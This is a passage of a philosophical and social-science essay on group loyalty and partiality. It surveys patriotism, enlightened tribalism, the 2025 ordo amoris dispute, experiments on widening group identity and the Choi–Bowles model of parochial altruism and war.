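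A patriot in MacIntyre's sense may oppose governments and policies, but he does not question the nation itself, understood as a project that earlier generations began and later ones carry on. MacIntyre's example was Adam von Trott, a German diplomat whom the Nazis hanged after the failed attempt to kill Hitler in 1944. Trott tried to overthrow Hitler from within because he also wanted to save the German state founded in 1871. MacIntyre called patriotism a permanent source of moral danger, and accepted that it might require someone to support an undertaking that was bad for humanity as a whole. He thought impartialism was dangerous too, because it weakens the ties that hold a community together, and no country can rely on soldiers who weigh each war from a neutral standpoint.

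### Enlightened tribalism

While Scheffler, Miller and MacIntyre argue from what relationships and communities mean to their members, Faria, Anomaly and Willy (2024), in *Enlightened Tribalism*, argue mainly from evolution. By tribalism they mean little more than in-group favouritism. They follow Plato and Aristotle in tying the good life to the common good of a particular people, and they reject both blind loyalty and undiscriminating universalism as extremes. They argue that people have to favour somebody because attention and altruism are scarce, and that people may favour their nation for the same kind of reason that they favour their family and friends. Doing so does not require them to attack outsiders or refuse to cooperate with them.

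Scarcity means that nobody can help everyone, but it doesn't determine whom to help first. A doctor with ten doses and a hundred patients could treat the sickest, draw lots or treat her cousins. To justify favouring insiders, a partialist needs a further reason, such as Scheffler's, or the practical point that people usually know better what those near them need.

Faria and colleagues also argue that loyalty gives life meaning. People find purpose in their families, faiths and communities, and few would make large sacrifices for strangers. They expect a society that suppresses common identity in the name of tolerance to split into classes, clans and political blocs that get on worse than before. They also argue that rivalry between groups encourages invention, and point out that classical Greece and early modern Europe were collections of competing and often warring states. They add that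 a single worldwide culture could fail everywhere at once, whereas many separate ones give the species a better chance of surviving a plague or a sudden change of climate. The argument from meaning is the most persuasive of these, but it supports belonging in general, since a person can find purpose in a choir or a lifeboat crew without favouring its members in hiring or voting.

People who would limit group loyalty rather than eliminate it doubt every method of escaping tribalism. If drugs or genetic treatments could make people care about everyone, the first groups to use them would be easy targets for the others, and it is unrealistic to expect all groups to start on the same day. Markets can make self-interested strangers cooperate, as Sauer hoped, but they depend on governments to enforce contracts, and governments protect their own industries. Buchanan and Powell rely on prosperity,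 which wars, epidemics or volcanic eruptions can end.

Faria and colleagues base their main argument on reproduction, asking readers to imagine two clusters of genes in a population. People with cluster A cooperate with other groups only when their own group gains by it, while people with cluster B are generous even to those who give nothing back. Over time A will outbreed B, partly because A's carriers accept help from B's carriers and keep the benefits for themselves. Faria and colleagues also cite computer simulations in which groups that favour their own displace the rest, and conclude that evolution will replace cosmopolitan cultures with more tribal ones in the long run.

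Cluster B is a poor model of what most cosmopolitans want, because its carriers cooperate with everyone. Someone who cooperates with foreigners and compatriots alike, but stops when either cheats, belongs to neither cluster, so the example does not show that A would outbreed people like her. The argument also fits poorly with the claim that loyalty does not need hostility. Faria and colleagues say that limiting outsiders' reproduction is also an advantage, and that altruism evolves only where groups compete. If selection favours loyalty for those reasons, it favours some hostility too. They claim only that enlightened tribalism could keep hostility under control, not that it would remove it.

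### Births and converts

Faria and colleagues accept that a culture can grow by attracting people born outside it as well as through births. They also grant that culture changes faster than genes, that many people are not hardwired for tribalism, and that cosmopolitan ideas could win despite low birth rates if they spread widely enough. They doubt this will happen, because they see resistance to liberal ideas in much of the world, including Western Europe.

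A simple calculation shows how much depends on the children who leave. Suppose that couples in a loyal group raise three children each, and couples in the open society around it raise 1.6. Left alone, the open society would shrink by a fifth every generation. Now suppose that a quarter of the loyal group's children leave for the open society and adopt its ways, including its family size, and that nobody moves in the other direction. The loyal group still grows, by a factor of 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 per generation. But the open society does not disappear. It settles at about 54 percent of the total population and then grows at the same rate as the loyal group, which keeps supplying it with people. More generally, if the loyal group's children would multiply it by *g* in a generation, the open society's by *h*, and a fraction *s* of the loyal group's children leave, the open society ends up larger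 than the loyal group by a factor of

*sg* / (*g*(1 − *s*) − *h*),

as long as the loyal group, after its losses, still grows faster than the open society would alone. If only a tenth of the children leave, the open society settles at about 21 percent, and if a third leave, at about 71 percent.

Some groups have relied on births to keep up their numbers, and others on newcomers. The Amish in the United States have large families and keep most of their children, and their numbers double roughly every twenty years. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, relied wholly on converts and adopted children. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none now. For centuries many large European cities had more deaths than births and depended on migrants from the countryside. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that early Christianity grew by about 40 percent a decade,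 from roughly 1,000 people in the year 40 to nearly 34 million in 350. Stark thought that Christians had more surviving children than pagans, but births alone could hardly have kept up that pace for three centuries.

Whether tribal countries have more children also depends on how one measures tribalism. Faria and colleagues associate high fertility with poorer, more tribal countries. But in the survey by Cappelen and colleagues, the Chinese favoured insiders far more than the Ethiopians did, and Chinese women now average about one child each, compared with about four for Ethiopian women. So birth rates do affect which cultures last, but the cultures that favour insiders most don't reliably have the highest birth rates.

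### Whether lasting longer makes a way of life better

Even if loyal groups did outlast all others, that would not show that their way of life is better. A slave-owning empire might outlast every society that had freed its slaves, but that would not make slavery any better. Defending loyalty because evolution will preserve it makes the same mistake as the debunking argument, which rejects loyalty because evolution produced it, since neither the origin of a practice nor its survival shows by itself whether the practice is right.

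Faria and colleagues say that people should judge political ideas by their consequences over long periods. Survival matters to that judgement because a culture that has died out cannot do anyone any good. A generous society that would predictably give way to a cruel one has a reason to protect itself, and an impartialist should accept that reason as readily as a partialist. But this argument justifies loyalty as a means of defence, and only as much of it as the defence needs, and it leaves open what is worth defending.

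Among their examples of bad tribalism, Faria and colleagues criticise Uganda for expelling its Indian minority and Zimbabwe for driving out white farmers, on the grounds that the expulsions damaged the economy. They criticise Nazi Germany because its rigid idea of the German people cost it scientists and allies and left the country smaller, occupied and divided. All of this is true, but it suggests that these policies were wrong because they failed, and the Nazis' crimes would have been no less wrong had they won. Faria and colleagues also admire the creativity of classical Greece, although its warring cities lost their independence to Macedon in 338 BC. If those cities are still worth admiring, survival is not the only thing that counts.

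### Patriotism and racism

The American philosopher Paul Gomberg argued in *Patriotism Is Like Racism* (1990) that people who reject racial preference on moral grounds must reject national preference on the same grounds. He was answering Stephen Nathanson, who had defended a "moderate patriotism" in which people care more about their own country but respect everyone's rights. Suppose an employer hires only white people. He hates nobody, and would jump into a river to save a drowning black man, but he prefers his own kind. Most people think he acts wrongly and that his lack of hatred is no excuse. It is hard to see why the same defence should work for an employer who prefers compatriots. In *Racisms* (1990), Kwame Anthony Appiah used the term "intrinsic racists" for people who favour their own race whatever its members are like, and observed that they often compare the race to a family.

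Nathanson replied that racists deny the equal worth of outsiders and moderate patriots do not. That distinguishes moderate patriots from hateful racists, but not from an employer who accepts that everyone has equal worth and still mildly favours applicants of his own race. A better reply has to explain why sharing a nation gives people a reason to favour one another when sharing a skin colour does not.

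Thomas Hurka argued in *The Justification of National Partiality* (1997) that partiality is appropriate between people who share a history of doing good or suffering together. A married couple has such a history. Members of a nation have a weaker form of it, since they know each other less, but together they may have built institutions that benefit millions. People who merely look alike have no such history. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that a state owes its members a justification it does not owe everyone, because it forces them to obey laws that it makes in their name. On this account, people have special claims on each other because they live under the same laws, whatever their ancestry.

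These tests would rule out the favouritism of the boys in Tajfel's experiments, whose groups had built nothing together and lived under no common authority. But some groups defined by race also pass the tests. Black Americans share a long history of oppression and of resisting it together, and Hurka's test would count that history as a ground for solidarity. It might also count the history of white settlers who built schools and courts for themselves on land they had taken from others, unless the test also covered how the group treated outsiders. Hurka's requirement that the shared history be good partly addresses this problem, but members of a group usually judge their own history generously.

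Faria and colleagues cannot easily use any of these replies. They accept that people often feel loyal to a religion or a nation that includes several races, and that groups grow stronger by taking in new members. But they also say that cooperation is often strongest within genetic clusters, that evolution has produced several human natures instead of one, and that kinship can make some people more valuable than others. If loyalty is good because it helps a group survive and reproduce, then racial loyalty is good whenever it has that effect. Gomberg's comparison is much more damaging to that view than to Scheffler's.

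### The order of love

Partialism became a public controversy in early 2025. On 30 January the US vice president, JD Vance, said in a Fox News interview that an American's compassion belongs first to fellow citizens, though this did not mean hating foreigners. He called it a very Christian idea to love your family, then your neighbour, then your community, then your fellow citizens, and only then turn to the rest of the world. The British politician Rory Stewart called this "less Christian and more pagan tribal". According to Catholic World Report's *What is the 'ordo amoris'?* (2025), Vance told him to google *ordo amoris*, Latin for "the order of love". He also asked whether Stewart really thought he owed a distant stranger the same as his own children.

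The phrase comes from Augustine, who used it in *The City of God* to define virtue. In *On Christian Doctrine* he wrote that people should love everyone equally but, since they cannot help everyone, should attend chiefly to those whom place, time or circumstance has brought close to them, as if by lot. This is the argument from scarcity again, combined with the view that those close to us matter no more than anyone else. Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, gave closeness more weight. He thought that people should love their relatives more intensely and provide first for those most closely connected to them. But he also thought that a man should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before his own father, if the father's need is less urgent.

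Pope Francis answered on 10 February in his *Letter of the Holy Father to the bishops of the United States* (Vatican, 2025). Without naming Vance, he wrote that Christian love "is not a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people. He told Christians to look for the true order of love in the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured man from a hostile people, and in a fraternity open to everyone. He condemned mass deportation for harming the dignity of people who had fled poverty or persecution, but recognised a nation's right to defend itself against people who have committed violent or serious crimes and accepted that governments may regulate migration.

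The two men need not disagree on the question that Vance put to Stewart, because the letter is compatible with parents having special duties to their children. They differ over what happens when a stranger's need is much greater than an insider's. Read literally, Vance's "then" and "after that" describe a queue, in which the rest of the world waits until compatriots have had their turn. Aquinas described something closer to a weighting, in which closeness counts for a lot but urgent need can outweigh it. The survey by Cappelen and colleagues shows how different these are in practice. On the researchers' assumption about the value of money, a person with the survey's average weighting should prefer the stranger once the stranger is more than 1.7 times poorer. Many people are ten or twenty times poorer than the average American, and a queue would give them nothing until every American had enough.

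Catholics disagreed about Vance's view. The philosopher Edward Feser called it correct, arguing that people are social animals whose obligations begin in the family and extend outwards to the community, the nation and then humanity. The Jesuit priest James Martin replied that Jesus often criticised people who put family first, and that the point of the parable is that everyone is a neighbour. The Jesuit magazine *America* objected that Vance's idea served to justify cancelling or suspending almost all US foreign aid. Catholic Moral Theology's *Parochial Altruism vs. Boundary-Crossing Love* accepts that care for those nearby is partly justified, because people have limited resources and close relationships are good in themselves, but argues that the tradition puts the urgent needs of distant strangers before the ordinary claims of neighbours. The Catholic Herald (2026) tried to reconcile the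 two sides by saying that Christians should wish everyone the same good things, though not necessarily to the same extent.

In a speech on 28 February, printed as *Vice President JD Vance at the 2025 National Catholic Prayer Breakfast*, Vance (2025) said the pope's criticism of the immigration policy had surprised him. He said he did not want to argue over who was right and would keep stating his views because this served the American people. He did not address the argument about the order of love.

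Vance's original remark began "as an American leader", and that phrase contains a better argument than the ranking does. A government acts on behalf of its citizens, as a trustee acts for the owners of a fund. A trustee may favour the owners without believing that they matter more than anyone else, but may not steal for them. This argument can support spending most tax money at home, but it does little to settle how a government may treat the foreigners it arrests, detains or deports.

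### The limits and who would enforce them

Scheffler, Miller and Nathanson, like Francis, treat outsiders as people with claims of their own. For Scheffler, special responsibilities give people strong reasons to act, but other reasons can override them. Miller held that nations must respect the basic rights of all human beings, must not exploit weaker nations, and should leave each people a fair chance to govern itself. On this view, a government may spend more on its own schools than on foreign ones, but it may not dump its toxic waste across the border to save its taxpayers money.

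The limits in *Enlightened Tribalism* are more conditional. Faria and colleagues want groups to cooperate on the basis of reciprocity and to keep altruism mostly for fellow nationals. They advise leaders to treat most other groups as adversaries, meaning competitors who may later become allies, and to check regularly whether those they regard as enemies still are. They accept that a principle of equal moral status could protect civilians and prisoners in war, but they doubt that it is a moral truth and think groups can observe it only while it does not seriously harm their own survival and reproduction. When reciprocity fails, they expect the stronger side to prevail, and hope at best that it will be "enlightened and civilizing". Outsiders therefore have least protection when a powerful group decides that respecting them would do it serious harm.

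Faria and colleagues leave it to the leaders of each group to enforce limits on loyalty. They address their case to theorists and statesmen because they think that myths, symbols and rituals hold ordinary people together better than reasoning does. They acknowledge that a corrupt leader could use their theory, enlightened tribalism, to justify atrocities, and reply that people can misuse any idea. That is true, but some ideas come with safeguards, while enlightened tribalism relies on the people who gain most from stirring up loyalty to restrain it.

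Within a country, outsiders and minorities can often turn to the law when others favour their own group. Employers may not hire by race, judges step aside when a relative appears before them, and many governments bar officials from hiring their own families. These rules leave people free to love whom they like and stop favouritism only where it would wrong others. They work because a court can punish a powerful family or an ethnic majority that breaks them.

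Countries seldom have such a court above them, and the exceptions depend on their consent. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist whom the government considered a threat to national security, because he risked torture in India. Britain, which had held him for more than six years, released him. Russia was bound by the same court until 2022, when the Council of Europe expelled it for invading Ukraine. The Russian parliament then voted to ignore the court's later rulings.

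## The case for widening the group

Limits on loyalty are hard to enforce when the two sides see each other as outsiders. Some people would therefore keep the favouritism that impartialists object to but change who counts as an outsider. A Bavarian who began to think of Prussians as fellow Germans in 1871 was as partial as before, but to more people.

### From the household to humanity

The Stoic philosopher Hierocles described a way of widening the group in the second century AD. In a passage translated in Ramelli's *Hierocles the Stoic* (2009), he pictured each person at the centre of a set of circles. The smallest holds the person's own mind and body, and the others hold, in order, immediate family, close relatives, more distant relatives, the local district, the tribe, the city, neighbouring cities, people of the same ethnicity and the whole human race. Hierocles advised people to keep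 drawing the circles inward by treating those in each circle more like those in the next one in. One way was to call cousins "brothers", and uncles and aunts "fathers" and "mothers", because he thought such names strengthen affection as well as express it.

Hierocles did not expect the circles to merge. He accepted that goodwill weakens somewhat as blood ties become more distant, and he thought it madness to court strangers while neglecting one's own brothers. If someone moved everybody one circle inwards, they would treat fellow citizens as they now treat members of their tribe, but people on the far side of the world would still come last.

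In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that tribes whose members were brave, loyal and ready to help one another had defeated other tribes, and that this had spread the social instincts. As small tribes joined into larger communities, people would reason that they ought to extend their sympathies to their whole nation, including members they had never met. After that, Darwin wrote, "there is only an artificial barrier" to stop those sympathies from reaching all nations and races. He added that people take a long time to see those who look or live very differently from them as fellow creatures.

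Darwin's account explains how tribes grew into nations better than it explains how the group could widen to include all of humanity. Tribes that joined together became stronger against their rivals, and many joined only because others had conquered them. No rival forces all of humanity to unite. Darwin relied on reason, teaching and public opinion for that last step.

### Justice as a larger loyalty

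The American philosopher Richard Rorty relied less on reason. His essay *Justice as a Larger Loyalty* (1997) begins with people who would hide a relative from the police, and might even lie in court to protect him. Most of them would feel torn if an innocent person went to prison as a result, and more so if that person was a neighbour than if it was a stranger of another race or nation. People usually call this a conflict between loyalty and justice. Rorty suggested calling it a conflict between loyalty to a small group and loyalty to a larger one, and using "justice" to mean loyalty to the largest group a person currently cares about.

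Followers of Immanuel Kant object that justice comes from reason and binds everyone, whereas loyalty comes from feeling. Rorty argued that groups that reach an agreement without force have already begun to form a community, so becoming more reasonable and becoming loyal to a larger group are the same process. He thought moral progress came mostly from imagination, as people learned to see strangers as fellow sufferers.

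Rondel (2015), in *Appraising Justice as Larger Loyalty*, accepts much of this account of progress but rejects the definition of justice as a larger loyalty. People can demand justice and complain to whoever denies it, but they cannot demand loyalty in this way, because it is an inclination of the heart. The definition also implies that a slave owner who did not count his slaves among "us" did them no injustice by his own standards, yet most people think he was wronging them all along. Rorty could answer that we call his conduct unjust from within our own larger group, and that nobody can judge from outside every group.

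People can favour widening the group without settling this dispute. Singer could welcome larger loyalties as a way to get people to give everyone's interests more weight. The practical question is whether people's sense of "us" can be changed on purpose.

### How two groups become one

The American psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio think widening the group can reduce bias. Their common in-group identity model, which Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues explain in *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*, builds on the work of Tajfel and Turner. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the one they have in mind depends on the situation. A teacher or employer can therefore draw attention to a larger group that includes both sides, such as a school, a company or a nation, or give them a common goal. Once people think of both sides as one group, they extend to former outsiders the favouritism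 they already show to insiders. This reduces bias without their having to treat insiders any worse.

In 1989, Gaertner, Dovidio and two colleagues compared widening the group with encouraging people to see one another as individuals. They brought pairs of small groups together and led the members to see themselves as one group, as two groups or as separate individuals. Those who saw one group and those who saw separate individuals both showed less bias than those who still saw two groups. But those who saw separate individuals had come to like members of their original group less, while those who saw one group had come to like members of the other group more.

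An experiment from 1997 measured help instead of liking. The researchers told participants that they were "overestimators" or "underestimators", and later led some of them to see the two groups as one. Each participant then listened to a recording of a woman from one of the original groups who had fallen ill and could not finish a project, and could offer to put up posters for her. On average they offered to put up this many:

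| | For a member of their original group | For a member of the other group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants who still saw two groups | 4.83 | 2.25 |
| Participants who saw one group | 3.08 | 3.92 |

The bias against outsiders disappeared, but not quite as the model predicts. Outsiders gained 1.67 posters and insiders lost 1.75. If equal numbers of participants heard each recording, the average offer hardly changed, at 3.54 posters with two groups and 3.50 with one. This is a single experiment, and the averages are uncertain. Still, liking more people takes no time but putting up posters does, so people who widen their group may divide much the same amount of help among more people.

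### Whether cooperation carries over

Advocates of widening the group argue that its main advantage over eliminating group loyalty is that it keeps the habits that make groups work. Suppose two villages graze sheep on the same hillside. Within each village, people trust one another to keep their flocks small, feel a duty to do so, and fine anyone who cheats. But neither village holds back for the sake of the other, and together they ruin the grass. If the villagers lost their loyalty to their own village, perhaps nobody would bother to patrol the hill. If they came to see themselves as one community, the same trust, duty and fines could protect the whole hillside.

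Suppose people in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate with insiders 60 percent of the time and with outsiders 40 percent, and meet both equally often. Each expects a payoff of (*b* − *c*) × 0.5 per meeting, where *b* is the benefit a cooperator gives the other player and *c* is what the cooperator gives up. If they treat everyone as they now treat insiders, the bias disappears and the payoff rises to (*b* − *c*) × 0.6. If they treat everyone as they now treat outsiders, the bias also disappears, but the payoff falls to (*b* − *c*) × 0.4.

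Some laboratory evidence supports widening the group. Dovidio and colleagues describe an experiment by Wit and Kerr (2002), in which six people could each give resources to a fund that benefited all six. They gave most when the experimenter described them as one group of six, and least when described as two groups of three. Kramer and Brewer (1984) had students and other residents of a city draw on a shared resource. When it ran short, participants reminded that they all lived in the same city conserved more than those reminded of the difference between students and non-students.

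Punishment is a harder case, because widening the group may make people more lenient towards cheats. In *Group Identity and Social Preferences* (2009), the economists Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li found that people were 19 percent more likely to reward an insider than an outsider for good behaviour, but 13 percent less likely to punish an insider for bad behaviour. Leniency can prevent feuds, but it leaves the hillside less protected. The shepherds of one village also know who owns which of its sheep. They would not learn who owns the other village's sheep just by sharing a new name with it, so they would need records, wardens or regular meetings.

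### Keeping the smaller group

People often resist joining a larger group if they must give up a smaller one they value. Dovidio, Gaertner and Kafati (2000), in *Group identity and intergroup relations*, therefore argued for a dual identity, in which people keep their smaller group and also belong to the larger one. Someone can be both Black and American, or Scottish and British. Hierocles' circles have the same structure, since a citizen still belongs to a family.

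Dovidio and colleagues report that majority groups usually prefer a single common identity, while minorities prefer a dual one that also keeps their own group identity. In one experiment, White students at Colgate University in New York State watched a video interview with a Black student who was secretly working with the researchers. Asked how he saw himself, he gave one of four answers. The viewers could then volunteer to help a Black student organisation. They offered an average of 0.85 hours if he called himself a Colgate student, 0.55 if a unique individual, 0.30 if a Black Colgate student and 0.25 if a Black person.

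In a second experiment, the student in the video had fallen behind with his work because of pneumonia, and viewers could offer to put up posters for him. They offered an average of 2.73 when he described himself only as a Colgate student, 0.57 when he described himself as Black and 0.46 when he mentioned both, so mentioning both helped him no more than mentioning only his race.

These results give reason to doubt that a majority will welcome a dual identity, but they don't refute the case for it, because dual identity is meant to make minorities more willing to join the larger group and the experiments measured only how White students treated a Black student. The pattern also varies between countries. In Portugal, Rebelo, Guerra and Monteiro found that thinking of everyone as one group reduced bias more among Black children, while a dual identity reduced it more among White children. Guerra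 and colleagues suggested that the Black children, many from families who had recently come from Africa, wanted to be equal members, while the White children wanted to keep some distinction.

### Who defines the larger group

The psychologists Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel argued in 1999 that a common identity can make bias worse. They reasoned that people judge another group by the standards of a larger group that includes both. A physicist who pictures the typical scientist as someone in a laboratory will think a sociologist is a poor scientist. If he did not count sociologists as scientists, their methods would not bother him. Mummendey and Wenzel used the term "in-group projection" for the habit of picturing the larger group as being like one's own.

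Wenzel, Mummendey and Waldzus (2007), in *Superordinate identities and intergroup conflict*, reviewed the evidence. In one study, psychology students and business students rated both groups, and students in general, on 24 traits. The researchers measured how far each group was from the typical student as

*D* = √Σ(*g*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>i</sub>)²,

where *g*<sub>i</sub> is the group's rating on trait *i* and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the rating for students in general. A smaller *D* means that the group is more typical. Each group thought itself more typical than the other group thought it was. People's picture of the larger group can also change with the comparison they have in mind. When Germans compared themselves with Italians, they saw Europeans in general as less like Italians than they did when they compared themselves with the British.

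Any group can project its own traits onto the wider group, but the largest or most powerful one has the best chance of getting others to accept that view. After reunification, both East and West Germans thought West Germans were the more typical Germans, though West Germans saw a bigger gap. Across the studies, people who thought their own group more typical tended to have worse attitudes towards the other group. Cause and effect seem to run both ways. *Ingroup Projection as a Challenge of Diversity* (Wenzel, Waldzus and Steffens, 2016) describes a study that questioned Germans twice about immigrants and found signs that projection led to prejudice and prejudice to projection.

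People who identified strongly with both their own group and the larger one projected most. This is a problem for Gaertner and Dovidio, since a dual identity is supposed to produce such people. Projection also depends on what people think the larger group is like. When researchers asked Germans to describe the unity of Europe, the Germans rated themselves as more typically European than Poles. When asked to describe its diversity instead, they rated the two groups as equally typical. A larger identity with several accepted ways of belonging therefore seems safer than one with a single idea of the typical member.

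A dominant group may dislike a shared identity that emphasises diversity, because the group loses its special position. Strotmann (2007) found that Andalusians, whom Spaniards regard as very typical of Spain, identified with Spain less after thinking about its diversity. Peker, Crisp and Hogg (2010) also found that people identified less with a larger group when its description included more subgroups and traits. They identified with it more when the description showed clearly what each subgroup contributed.

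### A new "them"

A wider group may still exclude some people. Bavaria and Prussia, for example, were fighting a war against France when Bavaria joined the German Empire. Rorty wanted Americans to have a generous national identity based on their country's best impulses. The Boston Review essay *Cosmopolitanism and Difference* objected that he had overlooked how building an identity also creates outsiders. Its example was Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who in the 1830s traced American identity to Christianity, democracy, reason, agriculture and local self-government, a combination that left out Native Americans and atheists.

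Whether a merger still does good depends on how people treat those who remain outside. Suppose ten large groups of equal size mix at random, so that nine meetings in ten are between members of different groups. If the groups pair off into five, this falls to eight in ten. The average loss from favouritism is this share multiplied by (*b* − *c*)(*p* − *q*), so it falls by a ninth if people cooperate with insiders and outsiders as often as before. But if the larger groups distrust each other more, and the gap between *p* and *q* grows by more than an eighth, the loss is greater than before the merger. If the ten groups merge into two, the gap would have to grow by 80 percent to cancel the gain. The calculation leaves out war, and two large blocs can fight a much worse war than ten smaller groups.

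Defenders of widening reply that a group can have a boundary without being hostile to outsiders. They also point out that people can unite against non-human threats, such as a disease or a flood, without creating new enemies. However, that unity may fade when the danger has passed.

### A group with no outsiders

A group that includes all of humanity has no human outsiders, but it may inspire less loyalty than a nation or a football club does. The American psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued in *The Social Self* (1991) that people want both to belong and to be distinct, and are most loyal to groups that satisfy both wishes. Being human does not distinguish a person from anyone they meet, so it would not satisfy the wish to be distinct.

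Hierocles would answer that the outermost circle can be weaker than the inner ones, as long as it is strong enough that people will not wrong strangers and will help them in an emergency. Wenzel, Waldzus and Steffens note that people who identify more strongly with humanity also tend to care more about human rights and global inequality. This is a correlation, so people who already care about strangers may be more inclined to call themselves members of humanity.

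Including everyone does not make everyone equal within the group, either. Reese, Berthold and Steffens (2012) found that people in a rich country thought rich countries more typical of humanity than poor ones. Those who thought so more strongly also found global inequality more legitimate and were less willing to act to reduce it. A 2015 follow-up found the same pattern in people's actual donations.

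Rorty himself doubted that calling everyone "we" achieves much without the means to help them. In *Who Are We?* (1996), he compared the rich countries to a person with one loaf of bread and a hundred starving people to feed. He argued that if the rich decided they could not share without ruining themselves, they would in practice have stopped treating the poor as members of the same moral community, whatever they called them. *Class Politics and Cultural Politics* (Dieleman, 2019) connects *Who Are We?* with Rorty's essay on loyalty.

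## Whether loyalty must bring hostility

People who want to limit loyalty or widen the group assume that someone can be devoted to insiders without being hostile to outsiders. If loyalty always brings hostility, preserving loyalty also preserves conflict, and the case for eliminating both becomes much stronger. The best-known argument that it does comes from a computer simulation of prehistoric war.

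### A model in which they evolve together

Natural selection seems to work against both self-sacrifice for one's own group and hostility to other groups. People who make sacrifices for their group lose out while others benefit, and people who are hostile to other groups risk death and miss chances to trade. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles asked whether the two traits could spread together even if neither could spread alone.

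Everyone in their simulation is either an altruist or not, and either tolerant or "parochial", which in this model means hostile to every other group. That makes four types:

| | Altruist | Not an altruist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parochial | Helps insiders, provokes conflict and fights | Provokes conflict but will not fight |
| Tolerant | Helps insiders and trades with outsiders, but will not fight | Trades with outsiders and helps nobody |

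According to Choi and Bowles's own outline of the procedure, *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the simulation starts with 20 groups of 26 people, all of them tolerant and none of them altruists. Each generation then goes through the same steps:

1. Every group meets another group. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the share of tolerant people in one group multiplied by the share in the other. If 80 percent of each group is tolerant, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent.
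2. In a peaceful meeting, each tolerant person gains 0.001 for every tolerant person in the other group. Parochial people gain nothing.
3. A hostile meeting may turn into a war. The chance of war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, who do all the fighting, because evenly matched groups avoid battle. The group with more fighters either wins or draws. Each fighter on either side has a 14 percent chance of dying, and a losing group also loses many of its other members. Children of the winners take the places of the dead.
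4. Within each group, every altruist pays 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share equally.
5. People have children in proportion to their payoffs. A child inherits each trait separately from one parent or the other, with an occasional mutation, and a quarter of each group then moves elsewhere.

Suppose parochial altruists make up 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, and a meeting between the groups turns hostile. In the model, the chance of war is then 30 percent. If war comes, the first group has a 65 percent chance of winning and a 35 percent chance of a draw. If it wins, each surviving member of the losing group has a 75 percent chance of being killed, because the model sets that risk at 2.5 times the 30-point difference between the groups' shares of fighters.

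An altruist who gives up 0.01 gets back less than 0.001 of the benefit, so within any group the people who contribute nothing have more children. Parochial people also lose, because they miss out on trade. If a population has hardly any altruists, its parochial members provoke quarrels that nobody will fight, so they win no territory. Altruists also win no territory when hardly any members are parochial, though they still bear the loss of providing shared benefits. A group with plenty of people who have both traits wins wars and settles its children on the losers' land, which can make up for what its fighters lose as individuals. Each fighter would still leave more descendants by giving up either trait, which is why Choi and Bowles count fighting as altruism.

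Over 50,000 generations, the population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15 percent of people were altruistic, about 15 percent were parochial, only 4 percent were both, and 24 percent of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, about 85 percent had each trait, two-thirds had both, and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. Chance events occasionally pushed the population from one state to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Wars were most frequent when between 40 and 70 percent of people were parochial altruists. When nearly everyone was one, groups were too evenly matched to attack each other often.

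Choi and Bowles's finding that neither trait spreads alone depends partly on what they left out of their model. To isolate the effect of war, they fixed the size of the groups, so that a helpful group could outgrow a selfish one only by conquest, and they did not let helpful groups send out more migrants. Both restrictions made it hard for altruists to succeed. The model therefore shows that war could have sustained altruism, but not that altruism needs war. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, a review of research on our close relatives, mentions two rival explanations for human cooperation, the need to raise children together and the need to find food together. Favouritism can also evolve without war, as in Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's simulation, where agents can only help one another or decline to help.

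The model also assumes that only people hostile to outsiders fight, and this assumption matters more for anyone who wants to keep loyalty within limits. It leaves out people who trade with their neighbours in good times but fight when those neighbours attack, who are roughly the citizens moderate patriots admire. Choi and Bowles's assumption makes tolerant groups defenceless, and a simulation that included such people might turn out differently.

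Choi and Bowles wrote that nobody has found genes for these traits, and that their model shows only how such genes could have spread if they existed. According to *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025), most scholars now find the genetic version of the model implausible. A cultural version, in which people learn both traits from those around them, remains open and can work much faster.

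### How common war was

The warlike state depends on continuing wars. About 3.6 percent of its population dies in war in each generation, and Choi and Bowles cite evidence from archaeology and from recent small societies that the real figure was more than three times as high. Anthropologists disagree bitterly about whether early humans fought that much. Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, divides them into "deep rooters", who think war is at least as old as our species and perhaps much older, and "shallow rooters", who think it began when people settled down and took up farming. He defines war as killing by people acting together against members of another group, so a raid that kills one person counts.

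Both sides cite apes as evidence. Deep rooters point to chimpanzees, which raid their neighbours and sometimes take over their territory. Shallow rooters point to bonobos, since nobody has reported a bonobo killing a member of another group, and bonobos from different groups have groomed each other and shared food. Humans are equally related to both species, and the last ancestor that all three shared lived between six and nine million years ago. Chimpanzees and bonobos grew this different in about two million years, so there is little hope of working out how that ancestor behaved. Behaviour varies even among chimpanzees, and those in eastern Africa kill their neighbours more often than those at a well-studied site in the west.

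Bonobos are also less gentle than their reputation suggests. Males fight each other more often than male chimpanzees do, and at one reserve 15 percent of meetings between groups caused injuries. The primate study *Origins of violence* criticises the debate for treating aggression as a single trait that a species either has or lacks. It concludes that mild and lethal aggression evolved separately, which means a species can have constant minor fights and hardly ever kill.

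Recent hunter-gatherers give better evidence, but researchers have counted their wars in very different ways. In 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg searched accounts of 21 mobile foraging societies and found 148 killings, of which 34 percent happened in conflicts between groups. They concluded that foragers are not particularly warlike. Glowacki objects that Fry and Söderberg excluded 13 killings that many researchers would count, which would raise the share to 43 percent. More seriously, they treated a society as having no war deaths if the text they read didn't describe a specific death. They recorded no war among the Yukaghir of Siberia, although their source describes night watches against raiders, surprise attacks and the capture of girls. They did the same with the Andaman Islanders, whose raiding parties rushed sleeping camps at dawn.

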